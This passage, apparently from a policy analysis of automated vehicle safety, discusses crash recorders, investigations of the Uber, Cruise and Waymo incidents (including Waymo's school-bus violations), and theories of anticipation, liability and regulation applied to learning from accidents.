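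Koopman argues that such recommendations still put on record what the industry should be doing, and that the responses show who takes them seriously. This can help a state regulator or a cautious developer, but it does not protect anyone from a company that ignores the advice. Giving the NTSB power to enforce its recommendations might not help, because companies would have more reason to treat its investigators as opponents.

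### Recorders, software and access

The Tempe investigators could reconstruct the crash because Uber gave them data from the whole trip and they knew the exact software version. They checked the car's movements against data from Volvo's modules, which recorded 8 to 15 seconds around the impact. The operator said that just before the crash she had been using the tablet on which operators noted unusual events. But the tablet's log showed no interaction at that time, and streaming records showed that a programme had been playing on her phone.

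Volvo's modules alone would have shown that the car braked too late, but not that Uber's software kept reclassifying the woman. A conventional event data recorder has the same weakness, since it stores data such as speed, braking and seat belt use around a crash. Under an earlier UN regulation on automated lane keeping, the car also records when the system turns on or off and when it prompts the driver to take over. Those records can establish whether the driver or the system was in control, but they don't explain the system's decisions.

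The draft UN amendment specifies camera images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. In Tempe, these would have covered the whole period from the first detection to the impact. In San Francisco, a recording centred on the robotaxi's first impact would have begun 0.9 seconds after the woman stepped into the crosswalk and ended 1.8 seconds before the car finally came to rest. A recorder could capture the ending by continuing until the car had stopped for good.

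Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a more ambitious recorder in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017). Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously record the sensor data and relevant internal states of robots and other autonomous systems. For Uber's car, those states would include each classification and predicted path. They also wanted the recordings to help establish responsibility, so prosecutors might want the same data as safety investigators. That could make companies reluctant to record more than the law requires.

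Investigators also need the car's software, including its learned weights, settings and maps, because an update can change all of these before anyone examines the car. Koopman found no mention of a methodical plan at Cruise for preserving the car's configuration and communication logs, although the company did download the car's data.

Access to a company's data is of limited use to investigators without expertise and independence. Exponent's engineers spent several days at Cruise and examined the data frame by frame, but they used Cruise's software, and Cruise was paying them. They did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the driving system. The NTSB was independent, but it relied on Uber for a playback of the sensor data. An investigating agency needs its own specialists and tools to check what a company shows it.

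### Crash reports and British inspectors

NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. Cruise had to file its first report within a day. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or injure a pedestrian. They report less serious ones monthly if the property damage exceeds $1,000.

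The longer deadline gives companies more time to check their facts, but it would not necessarily have prevented Cruise's omission. Cruise employees already knew about the dragging when the company filed the one-day report, and the company left it out again ten days after the crash. NHTSA can use the reports to find crashes and compare companies, but it still needs recordings and interviews to establish why a crash happened. The order does not cover a car that breaks a traffic law without hitting anything.

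Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for statutory inspectors to investigate incidents involving authorised automated vehicles. Their purpose is to understand and reduce risks, not to establish blame or liability. They will have legal powers to enter premises, examine evidence and require people to provide information, so they will depend less on a company's cooperation than Quinn Emanuel did. In 2025 the government planned to implement the act fully in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the inspectors have no record to judge yet.

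### Rerunning a crash

Investigators can feed the sensor data recorded in an incident to the original version of the driving software and check that it makes the same decisions. They can then change one part of the software and see whether it would have acted differently. Air crash investigators can recreate a flight in a simulator, but they cannot put the same pilots back in the same situation, because the pilots would already know what happened.

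The recording matches what the altered software would have sensed only until that software changes the car's movement. If the new version brakes four seconds earlier, the cameras would have filmed the road from different positions, and the pedestrian might have reacted differently. From then on, investigators need a simulator to supply the missing data, and their conclusion depends on its accuracy.

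Volvo simulated how its own emergency braking would have responded in the Tempe crash, using 20 variations of the woman's path and speed. The SUV avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. But Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and the SUV was travelling at about the system's 43 mph limit for responding to pedestrians. A physical test by the British organisation Thatcham Research provides better evidence. Thatcham tested the same model of car at the same speed with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

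Uber reran the crash with its September 2018 software. According to the NTSB, the new version would have recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is evidence that the new software could handle that scene, but weaker evidence that it could handle similar ones, because Uber's engineers knew about the crash when they changed the software.

It also does not show which change would have prevented the crash. Uber had altered how the system combined sensor data, predicted paths and braked in emergencies. Investigators could test these changes by restoring the old version of one part at a time. For example, if the car hit the woman only when they restored the old path prediction, then the new path prediction was necessary to avoid this crash.

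A rerun is less informative when the part being tested is a neural network. Suppose investigators erase the bicycle from the recorded images and the network then classifies the woman as a pedestrian. The bicycle clearly affected the classification, but erasing her coat might have had the same effect. The altered images might also be unlike anything in the training data, so the network's output could be misleading. To find out why the network had learned to respond this way, investigators would need to examine its training data and perhaps retrain it with more examples of people pushing bicycles. Even then, they might discover how to prevent the mistake without learning exactly what caused it.

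The Tempe report has a similar gap. The NTSB could explain clearly why changing the classification was dangerous, because engineers had written the rule that discarded the woman's earlier positions. It does not explain why the software classified her as a vehicle at one moment and an unknown object the next. Uber could still make the car safer without knowing why, by keeping those positions and allowing the car to brake sooner.

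## What did the Waymo school bus violations show about each method?

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped to pick up or drop off children. Waymo's monitoring recorded the problem about a week after the faulty software reached most of the fleet, and its engineers soon found a cause. But the violations continued after the fix, and most of the public evidence about them comes from people outside the company.

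### A new prediction and an old feature

Waymo explained the violations in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form manufacturers file with the regulator when they recall a product. The software had long included a feature to stop cars from blocking "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. As a result, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

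Neither part was obviously wrong by itself. Moving out of a bus's way is usually good driving, and the new predictions may have been more accurate on average than the old ones. A test of the predictions alone could have missed the fault, as could one that ended once the car had stopped. Catching it required a test that continued until the bus pulled in its stop arm. Waymo does not say in the recall report which tests it ran on the release, but they did not prevent the defect from reaching the road.

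Past mileage could not reveal the fault either. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, but they drove all of those miles before this release, and a software update weakens the evidence from earlier versions.

### Fifty-six days

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. On 22 September, its field monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo later determined that this was the first known event caused by the defect.

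In October Waymo's engineers investigated why cars were passing stopped buses more often, found the cause and wrote a fix. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send out the fix without waiting for the next scheduled release. The update went out to the cars in stages from 5 November and reached the last of them on 17 November, 56 days after the first known event. At NHTSA's estimate of two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in those 56 days.

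Some of the delay was reasonable, since engineers have to find the cause of a fault before they can fix it, and a rushed fix can add new faults. But a safety performance indicator could have triggered a review the first time a car passed a stopped school bus. Drivers have almost no good reason to pass a bus with its stop arm out, so Waymo did not need to wait for a trend. The indicator would still miss cases where the car failed to recognise the bus or its signals.

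### What outsiders saw

On the same day as Waymo's first known event, one of its cars in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its other side, passing near children who were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the incident, but neither NHTSA nor Waymo says whether it was the event that Waymo's monitoring had recorded.

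NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from the media and opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. It reasoned that a fleet driving so many miles had probably done the same thing before. Koopman contends in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo reacted only when public pressure began. The monitoring record of 22 September shows that Waymo had data on the problem very early. But Waymo says only that its engineers found the cause in "October", so it is unclear whether they found it before or after the regulator contacted the company.

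The best independent evidence came from Austin, Texas, where the school district installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that the cameras had recorded 12 Waymo violations by the time the district wrote to the company on 29 October. On 5 November, Waymo told the district that software updates were in place.

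Austin ISD's letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), reported a total of 19 violations, five of them since Waymo's message. In one, a car passed a bus "while the student was still in the road", according to the letter as quoted in Claims Journal's *NHTSA Probing Reports of Waymos Illegally Passing School Buses 19 Times* (2025).

Those five violations show that Waymo's assurance to the district was premature, but not that the fix had failed. The 19 clips end on 14 November, according to Hoodline's *Austin Schools Blast Waymo After 19 Robotaxis Blow Past Buses* (2025), and some cars did not receive the update until 17 November.

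### The decision to keep driving

The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. Koopman argues that the company should have treated stopped school buses as outside its operational design domain and avoided them as much as possible. Districts publish their bus stops and times, so Waymo could have routed cars around many of the stops.

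In 2026, Waymo responded more cautiously to other problems, including driving near construction zones. Its Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until engineers could find and address the causes, according to a recall report (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

Leaving freeways disrupts a robotaxi service less than closing for more than eight hours of every school day, since cars can often take other streets. But the freeway case suggests that Waymo could have imposed a narrower restriction around school buses while it looked for the cause. Waymo had enough information from monitoring to act, but it kept driving, which exposed more children to the hazard.

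No child in Austin was hit, but that is weak evidence that the behaviour was safe. The Texas Tribune reported in March 2026 that the district had issued Waymo 25 tickets since August. By the rule of three, 25 passes without a collision are compatible with a risk of up to about one in eight per pass. The true risk was probably much lower, because Waymo says the sensors and software for avoiding people kept working as the cars passed.

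### A recall after the repair

On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked in an email whether Waymo had paused operations, had a fix and planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall eight days later, and the company filed the recall report on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had already received the update.

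The recall therefore did not change how Waymo's vehicles drove. It was useful because it put Waymo's explanation on the public record and gave NHTSA a specific remedy to evaluate. The only remedy in the recall report is the November update, although Koopman counts the recall as another failed attempt at a fix.

Koopman's criticism of the explanation is stronger. Many of the videos show cars that did not visibly slow down, whereas the recalled defect affected cars that were already stopped or stopping. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all from 25 September to 14 November, while Austin's cameras recorded 19 violations that autumn. Some of the other seven may have had a different cause, or they may have had the same cause without Waymo linking them to it.

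The recall probably identified a real cause of the violations, but not the only one. Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* traces the violations to the first week of classes in August, about a month before Waymo deployed the release widely. Either a few cars already had the new software or something else was wrong. The November update contained other improvements for handling stopped school buses, which suggests that Waymo had seen more than one weakness.

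### The wrong answer on 12 January

The clearest example of another cause came after the fix. NTSB's preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car on East Oltorf Street in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. A school bus coming the other way had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

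The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three human-driven cars then passed the bus in the adjacent lane. The Waymo car contacted remote assistance and asked, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five driven by people, and nobody crashed.

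This time the car did much of what a runtime monitor is for, since it stopped, requested help in an uncertain situation, and waited. The safeguard failed because one wrong answer was enough to send the car past the bus. Moving should have required much stronger evidence than staying, because a wrong decision to move could have killed a child, while an unnecessary wait would have delayed an empty car by a minute or two.

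Waymo could require a second agent to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, but that would help less if both agents see the same poor image. Koopman suggests a simpler rule of treating every stopped school bus as if it were loading, whatever its signals show. The car would then need help only to decide whether a stopped vehicle was a school bus.

NHTSA had asked Waymo about this hazard forty days earlier. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it asked the company to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria for letting a car proceed. But the request itself did not change how Waymo's system worked, and the recall dealt only with the driving software.

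The district's cameras could show that a car had passed the bus, but not that a human agent in another state had told the car the signals were inactive. Finding that out required access to the exchange between the car and the agent. The NTSB has yet to explain why the agent gave that answer. Its investigators would need to know what images the agent saw, how long the agent had to decide, and whether the agent understood that the answer would let the car proceed. As of its latest published update, on 3 March 2026, the NTSB had not determined the probable cause of this incident or the others in Austin.

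### Did the fix work?

Waymo and the district tested the cars together in early December. Waymo brought two cars, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers for four hours. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed the test. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations in total, including the 12 January incident.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update on 17 November 2025.

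This shows that the update did not end the violations, but it may still have made them less frequent. Only about nine weeks passed between the wide deployment of the faulty release and the end of the repair, while nearly a year had passed since then. If, to use invented figures, there were 20 incidents in the first nine weeks and 30 in the next 50 weeks, most would have come after the repair, yet the weekly rate would have fallen by nearly three-quarters.

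Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that NHTSA has kept the total confidential, so outsiders cannot do this calculation with the real numbers. Austin's tickets do not explain why most incidents came after the update, because 19 of the 25 violations came before it was complete. NHTSA must either know of many later incidents from other sources, perhaps Waymo itself, or have left out many of Austin's early ones. Its opening document lists only eight citations from the district.

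Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, which St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, also reports. If true, this is encouraging, because the district counted an average of 1.5 violations a week in autumn 2025, and at that rate its cameras would have recorded about 30 in 20 weeks of school. But a citation requires a camera or a police officer, so a car could pass a bus without being cited where there is neither.

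Waymo said it believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Koopman reaches the opposite conclusion by comparing 24 violations among about 200 Waymo cars in Austin, or 12 per cent, with roughly 1 per cent for the city's human drivers. That comparison is unfair to Waymo because a robotaxi drives much further than a private car. If it drives four times as far, the twelvefold gap falls to threefold per mile. Koopman's figures also combine violations from before and after the update, so they cannot show whether the update worked.

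A fair comparison would divide violations by the number of stopped school buses that each group of drivers encountered. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many its cars had encountered. Comparing Waymo's violations per encounter before and after 17 November would show how much the update helped.

The causes of the later incidents matter as much as the rate. If cars were still moving off because their software classified them as blocking a bus, the November update was inadequate, and NHTSA could press for a new or wider recall. If remote agents gave wrong answers, or cars failed to recognise the bus's signals, the update could have fixed the defect it targeted and still left children at risk.

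## When can society afford to learn from accidents?

Society can accept learning about a hazard from accidents if the first accident does limited harm and people can fix the cause before many more happen. Waymo took 56 days to fix its school bus defect, and its cars hit no children in Austin during that time. That would have been far too long if every violation had killed a child.

### Anticipation and resilience

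In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky compared two strategies for dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage, as a regulator does by banning a drug until its maker has shown it is safe. Resilience means coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them. Wildavsky thought modern societies relied too much on anticipation. In its extreme form, which he called "trial without error", nobody may try anything without first guaranteeing that it will not go wrong.

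His main objection was that blocking trials also blocks learning. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book, quotes his reply to people who want to avoid new errors: "without these errors, there is also less new learning." Regulators must also guess which of many possible dangers are real, and each wrong guess uses up resources that could have helped with the dangers that do occur.

The sociologist James Short (1990) explains in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* that Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. Otherwise, he wanted to rely mostly on resilience.

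One objection to learning from accidents is that society cannot recover from some errors. Short's example is damage to the biosphere, which might pass a threshold beyond which recovery is impossible. Wildavsky had accepted this ten years before his book. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) said that people would need to "anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover" where the slightest error could cause a catastrophe. The disagreement is therefore about how many hazards are like this, and Wildavsky thought there were few.

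Short also objects that Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms without asking who receives them. A society can recover from a road death, but the person killed bears the harm and may never have used the product. Short also doubts that companies' short-term interests lead them to learn from errors as Wildavsky's theory requires. Cruise's silence about the dragging in San Francisco supports that doubt, because other companies can learn from an error only if they hear about it.

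### Rules beforehand or lawsuits afterwards

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, studied the related question of whether governments should regulate risky behaviour before it causes harm or let victims sue afterwards. A lawsuit comes too late to prevent the accident that led to it, but a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that determine which approach works better.

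The choice between liability and regulation depends partly on who knows more about the risk. A company usually understands its own product better than a regulator does, which favours liability. A regulator who cannot tell risky companies from safe ones has to set the same standard for all of them, which is too strict for some and too lax for others. Regulation has the advantage when the regulator knows something that companies do not, such as the results of industry-wide research.

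The next two factors, whether the injurer can pay and whether it can escape suit, weaken the threat of a lawsuit. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows how. Suppose a company spends x on safety, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society wants to minimise the total cost:

x + p(x)h

A company with assets y, which faces a lawsuit with probability q if it causes harm, minimises a different sum:

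x + p(x) × q × (the smaller of h and y)

Suppose a $200,000 sensor would remove a 1 per cent chance of an accident costing $50 million. The expected harm is $500,000, so the sensor is worth buying. But a company with only $10 million can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $100,000 and it saves money by leaving the sensor out. A rich company would do the same if victims sued only a third of the time, because its expected loss would be about $167,000. Courts could correct for the missing lawsuits by tripling the damages, but only if the company could pay them.

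*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring advanced AI, points out that large companies can also cause more harm than they can pay for. Requiring them to buy insurance can help.

The last factor is administrative cost. A regulator has to check companies whether or not they ever hurt anyone, whereas courts become involved only after harm. But each court case is expensive. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive.

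In Shavell's model, it is generally best to combine regulation with liability. A regulator sets a minimum standard, and the threat of lawsuits makes companies with riskier products do more than the minimum. If companies have very few assets or rarely face lawsuits, liability adds nothing and safety depends entirely on regulation.

Liability could become a weak incentive for safety once most cars drive themselves. *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shavell, 2019) considers two such cars that collide, costing each owner $25,000. If each manufacturer must compensate the other car's owner, it passes that cost on to its own customers. Each owner then receives $25,000 for the damage but pays $25,000 through the manufacturer's charges, and so ends up $25,000 worse off, just as with no liability. But the accident cost society $50,000, so neither owner has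 enough reason to demand a safer car. Shavell proposes that manufacturers pay the damages to the state instead, which would leave each owner facing the full $50,000. The problem arises because both parties own cars, so it does not apply when a car hits a pedestrian.

### When the response is an investigation

A learning investigation depends on different conditions from a lawsuit.

| Factor | Lawsuit | Learning investigation |
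|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The company must be able to foresee the risk, or the threat of a suit cannot change its design | Investigators can discover a risk that nobody foresaw, if the event left enough evidence |
| Money | The company must be able to pay for the harm | Someone must be able to pay for the remedy, which may cost far less |
| Escape | A victim must identify who caused the harm and sue | Someone must report the event, even if it hurt nobody |
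| Administrative cost | The parties pay again for each case | One inquiry can help a whole industry |

Cruise could expect to pay heavily for injuring a pedestrian, but its engineers still designed a car that pulled over without knowing what it had hit. An investigation can expose such an error and warn other companies, even after a near miss, when there is no injury to sue over.

However, an investigator's report gives a company little financial reason to change. Someone still has to order the remedy, or make the company pay for ignoring it. The prospect of a lawsuit also makes investigation harder. Koopman complains in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* that legal departments write crash reports to protect the company, and that no system exists for routine independent review.

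### Harm before correction

A simple model estimates how much harm a hazard does before anyone removes it:

harm before correction = exposure × event rate × delay to a fix × harm per event

Exposure is the number of hours the fleet operates each week. The delay runs from the day the hazard enters service until the fix reaches every unit, so it includes the wait for the first event.

Suppose 3,000 vehicles each run for 50 hours a week, or 150,000 hours in total. A hazard that causes one event per 100,000 hours would then cause 1.5 events a week, or 12 in eight weeks, which is about how long Waymo needed for the school bus fix. Those 12 events would do $24,000 of damage if each did $2,000, and would cause three deaths if one in four killed someone.

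A hazard that causes one event per 100 million hours will cause one in the fleet about every 13 years. Nearly all of the time before the hazard is fixed is spent waiting for the first event, so a faster investigation makes almost no difference. If the fix takes eight weeks after that event, an average of 0.012 further events will occur in the meantime. Learning from accidents therefore always requires at least one accident, however quickly engineers respond, and society has to be able to bear it.

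Near misses can let engineers learn with less harm. Suppose the rare hazard produces 49 near misses for every harmful event. The fleet would have a near miss or a harmful event about every 13 weeks, compared with one harmful event about every 13 years. If engineers noticed the first occurrence and fixed the cause eight weeks later, the chance that anyone had been harmed before the fix would be only about 3 per cent.

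Starting with a small fleet reduces exposure. With 100 vehicles, the hazard that causes one event per 100,000 hours would take 20 weeks to appear, on average, and cause 0.4 further events during an eight-week repair. In the full fleet, it would appear within about five days but cause 12 further events during the repair. Starting small fits Wildavsky's advice, which Short quotes, to "sample the unknown in small doses". But the hazard that causes one event per 100 million hours would take an average of 385 years to appear in a fleet of 100, so a small trial does not protect against rare hazards.

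In *Regulating Driving Automation Safety*, Wansley (2024) proposes rules that would reduce both exposure and delay. All new vehicles would send safety data and receive software updates remotely, and every crash would have to be reported. Regulators would use recalls to make developers restrict where a dangerous system operates until they have written safer code. If the software fix took eight weeks but a restriction took effect after one, the full fleet would encounter the more frequent hazard 1.5 times instead of 12.

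### Which hazards suit which method

Based on the model, it may help to sort hazards by how often they cause events, how severe those events are, and whether society can recover from them, though the examples are invented.

| Hazard | Example | Cost of learning from accidents | Suitable methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and minor | A delivery robot scrapes parked bicycles | Repair bills | Fleet monitoring, quick fixes, compensation |
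| Frequent and severe | A car misses pedestrians on unlit streets | Several deaths within weeks | Tests before launch, a small first fleet, restrictions on use |
| Rare and severe, but recoverable | A car drives on after an unusual collision | At least one death or serious injury, perhaps after years | Hazard analysis, near-miss reports, independent investigation |
| Rare and irreversible | A robot at a chemical plant releases a gas that makes a town permanently uninhabitable | A loss that nobody can undo | Designs that rule out the event, independent barriers, approval before use |

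Testing works well for frequent, severe hazards because they appear soon enough for testers to find them. By the rule of three, about 300,000 failure-free hours would show with 95% confidence that a hazard causes fewer than one event per 100,000 hours. A hundred test cars with attentive safety drivers, driving 50 hours a week each, would take 60 weeks to log those hours, and engineers could shorten that by staging the dangerous encounters.

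For rare and irreversible hazards, failure-free testing would take far too long, and there may be no chance to apply the lessons of an accident. Some people put the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI models in this group. Approval for systems with these hazards has to rest on the design and the argument for it. If engineers cannot make a convincing argument, the remaining options are not to deploy the system or to limit it to places where a failure could not do irreversible harm.

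The 737 MAX shows that a hazard society can recover from may still be too severe to leave in service during an investigation. The second crash came only 19 weeks after the first. When each crash can kill more than 150 people, it makes sense to ground the fleet after the first one, before anyone is sure of the cause. Investigators can then take the time they need without exposing more passengers to the hazard.

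### Shared defects and unreported events

Learning from accidents is least reliable when many units fail together. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, cite a faulty software update, a power cut that disables traffic signals, and an overloaded mobile network as examples. Thousands of cars with the same software could all make the same mistake at once, which human drivers rarely do.

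Suppose that once in 13 years, a network failure makes every moving vehicle in the fleet behave dangerously. Before the failure, the fleet's record would look as clean as it does for the rare hazard above. But about 900 of the 3,000 vehicles are on the road at an average moment, so if one in 100 of them injures someone, nine people are hurt within minutes. Even a fast repair would come too late to prevent those injuries. An analyst therefore has to treat the failure of the whole fleet as one event and ask whether society can bear it.

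Sending an update to a few vehicles first can catch a defect that appears soon after installation, but not one that stays hidden until the network fails. To guard against hidden defects of this kind, engineers could cut off the network during tests and give each vehicle a safe response that works without it. Short emphasizes that Wildavsky's argument for backups holds only if one part can fail without its backup failing too.

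The model also gives too low a figure if the analyst assumes that people will notice events promptly. Suppose that witnesses report only one event in ten, and that the company needs five reports to recognise a pattern. At 1.5 events a week, the company will recognise the pattern after about 33 weeks and 50 events. Harm from pollution can go unnoticed for much longer, because an illness may appear years after the exposure and have several possible causes. Shavell gives such harms as examples of those that do not lead to lawsuits. Accident investigators are equally likely to miss them, which is a strong reason to regulate them in advance.

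### The cost of waiting

If a system is already safer than what it replaces, keeping it off the road also leads to deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios from a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. In the first, cars that are 10 per cent safer than human drivers go on sale in the United States in 2020, become about 90 per cent safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators don't allow the cars until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

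In all 500 scenarios Kalra and Groves examined, early introduction saved more lives over the long term, and in most it also saved more over the short term. The gain comes partly from the extra years of use and partly from the assumption that cars improve faster when they drive more.

These figures depend on assumptions that users supply about how quickly the cars spread and improve, as Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, so they are not forecasts. The scenarios also assume that the first cars are 10 per cent safer, but no developer could have shown before launch that its cars would reduce deaths by that much. Still, a regulator who demands near perfection may cause more deaths than one who accepts a modest improvement.

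In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes a surgeon who makes the same case for today's robotaxis. Medical researchers stop a trial early if a treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical, and the surgeon sees a similar "public health imperative" to expand autonomous vehicles. The comparison is reasonable for a service with a strong record on injuries. But unlike a drug, a car's software keeps changing after it has been tested, so each release needs fresh evidence.

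What the robotaxi replaces also matters. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article that supports the technology with reservations, notes that the average American vehicle is more than twelve years old and that moving trips to newer conventional cars could itself improve safety. Koopman and Widen add that features such as automatic emergency braking could hide the fact that a computer driver is worse than a person driving the same car. In that case, delaying the computer driver would cause no additional deaths if people could have the braking system without it.

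A short pause would lead to far fewer deaths than RAND's 20-year delay. At 25 mph, the fleet of 3,000 vehicles would drive 30 million miles in eight weeks. Koopman and Widen put the American death rate at about one per 74 million miles, so human drivers would cause about 0.4 deaths over that distance. If the vehicles halve that rate apart from the newly discovered hazard, withdrawing all of them for eight weeks would lead to about 0.2 additional deaths. The hazard that occurs 12 times in those weeks would cause more deaths than that if more than one event in 60 killed someone. Avoiding only the places where the hazard arises would keep most of the vehicles' safety benefit.

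### Average benefit and avoidable harm

Koopman and Widen regard a lower overall death rate as necessary but not sufficient. They object to harm that falls on a vulnerable group, and to harm that a company could prevent at reasonable cost. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that autonomous cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children hit on school crossings by speeding cars that ran a red light. He therefore wants cars to meet several separate limits, including no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group of road users.

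This extreme example shows that the distribution of harm matters, but it does not show how many lives it is worth giving up to make it fairer. Much of Koopman's argument is also a prediction that the public will reject such cars. Kalra, who shares that worry, told RAND that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths of all. She said the right time to introduce the cars was probably between "just better than average" and nearly perfect.

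Avoidability is the stronger part of the reply. A lower death rate is a good reason to keep a service running, but it doesn't justify leaving a fixable hazard in place. Waymo's overall safety record, for example, didn't justify continuing to send its cars past Austin's school bus stops. The reply also doesn't justify holding back every imperfect system. In *Safety Is Not Their First Priority*, Koopman accepts that if robotaxis were already 100 times safer than human drivers, it would be hard to justify withholding them until they were 1,000 times safer.

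Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Goodall, who doubts that people would accept a vehicle that killed 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. If those are yearly figures and engineers need eight weeks to remove the extra danger to pedestrians, withdrawing the vehicles during the repair would save about 15 pedestrians but lead to about 154 more occupant deaths. It would therefore be better to keep most of the vehicles running and restrict them where pedestrians are most at risk. Once the fix is ready, though, about two more pedestrians would die for each week the company delayed installing it, and the delay would save no occupants.

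## Which parts of aviation's system do not transfer?

Aviation's method of investigating accidents works in many other fields, but its process for approving designs is harder to copy because it depends on conditions that rarely exist outside commercial flying.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety: Lessons from Aviation* (Lala, Landwehr and Meyer, 2020) argues for borrowing from aviation anyway. When NASA began work on computerised flight controls, the FAA first wanted them to be as reliable as an aircraft's wings, which meant never failing. Engineers could not design to that, so in 1974 the FAA settled on a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. American road deaths run at about five per 10 million vehicle hours, 500 times that limit, and Lala and colleagues consider matching human drivers a very weak goal. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the FAA's limit applies to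 each failure condition separately. The original allowance for all of an aircraft's systems together was one in 10 million hours, a fifth of the road figure. Cars would still have to improve a great deal, without most of what helps aviation.

### The conditions behind aviation's record

| Condition | Automated vehicles | Small drones | Medical AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs change slowly | No | No | Sometimes |
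| Controlled surroundings | No | Partly | Partly |
| Trained operators | Remote staff only | A short written test | Trained in medicine, seldom in the model |
| Few manufacturers | Yes, for robotaxis so far | No | No |
| Mandatory outside approval | Not in the United States | Rarely | Only for software that counts as a medical device |
| Shared safety data | Mainly crash reports | Little | Little |
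| Global rules | Partly, from 2027 | Mostly national | Mostly national |

Aviation's slow pace of software change does not transfer. An airliner's flight software may stay the same for years, so evidence about it remains valid. Former NTSB chair Hart notes in *What Can Self-Driving Cars Learn From Aviation?* that software changes much faster in cars. Waymo's school bus defect, for example, arrived in a software update. But an operator can send out a repair just as quickly. Waymo's repair reached its whole fleet in 12 days, whereas the FAA ordered the redesigned 737 rudder system eight years after the Pittsburgh crash.

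**Controlled surroundings.** Air traffic controllers usually keep airliners several miles apart, or 1,000 feet apart in height. A car passes within a metre or two of pedestrians whom nobody directs. Drones fly in airspace that has rules but few barriers to stop a drone from breaking them. In January 2025, a drone tore a hole in the wing of a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles, although the FAA had closed the area to drones.

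The best reply is that a car can usually stop. Lala and colleagues compare the car to the automatic landing systems of the early 1970s, which had to survive a fault only for the few minutes of approach and landing. A car's backup computers likewise need to work only until the car reaches a safe place, which makes them simpler and cheaper. This doesn't help when the car's software wrongly treats a maneuver as safe, as the Cruise robotaxi's did when it pulled over with a pedestrian underneath.

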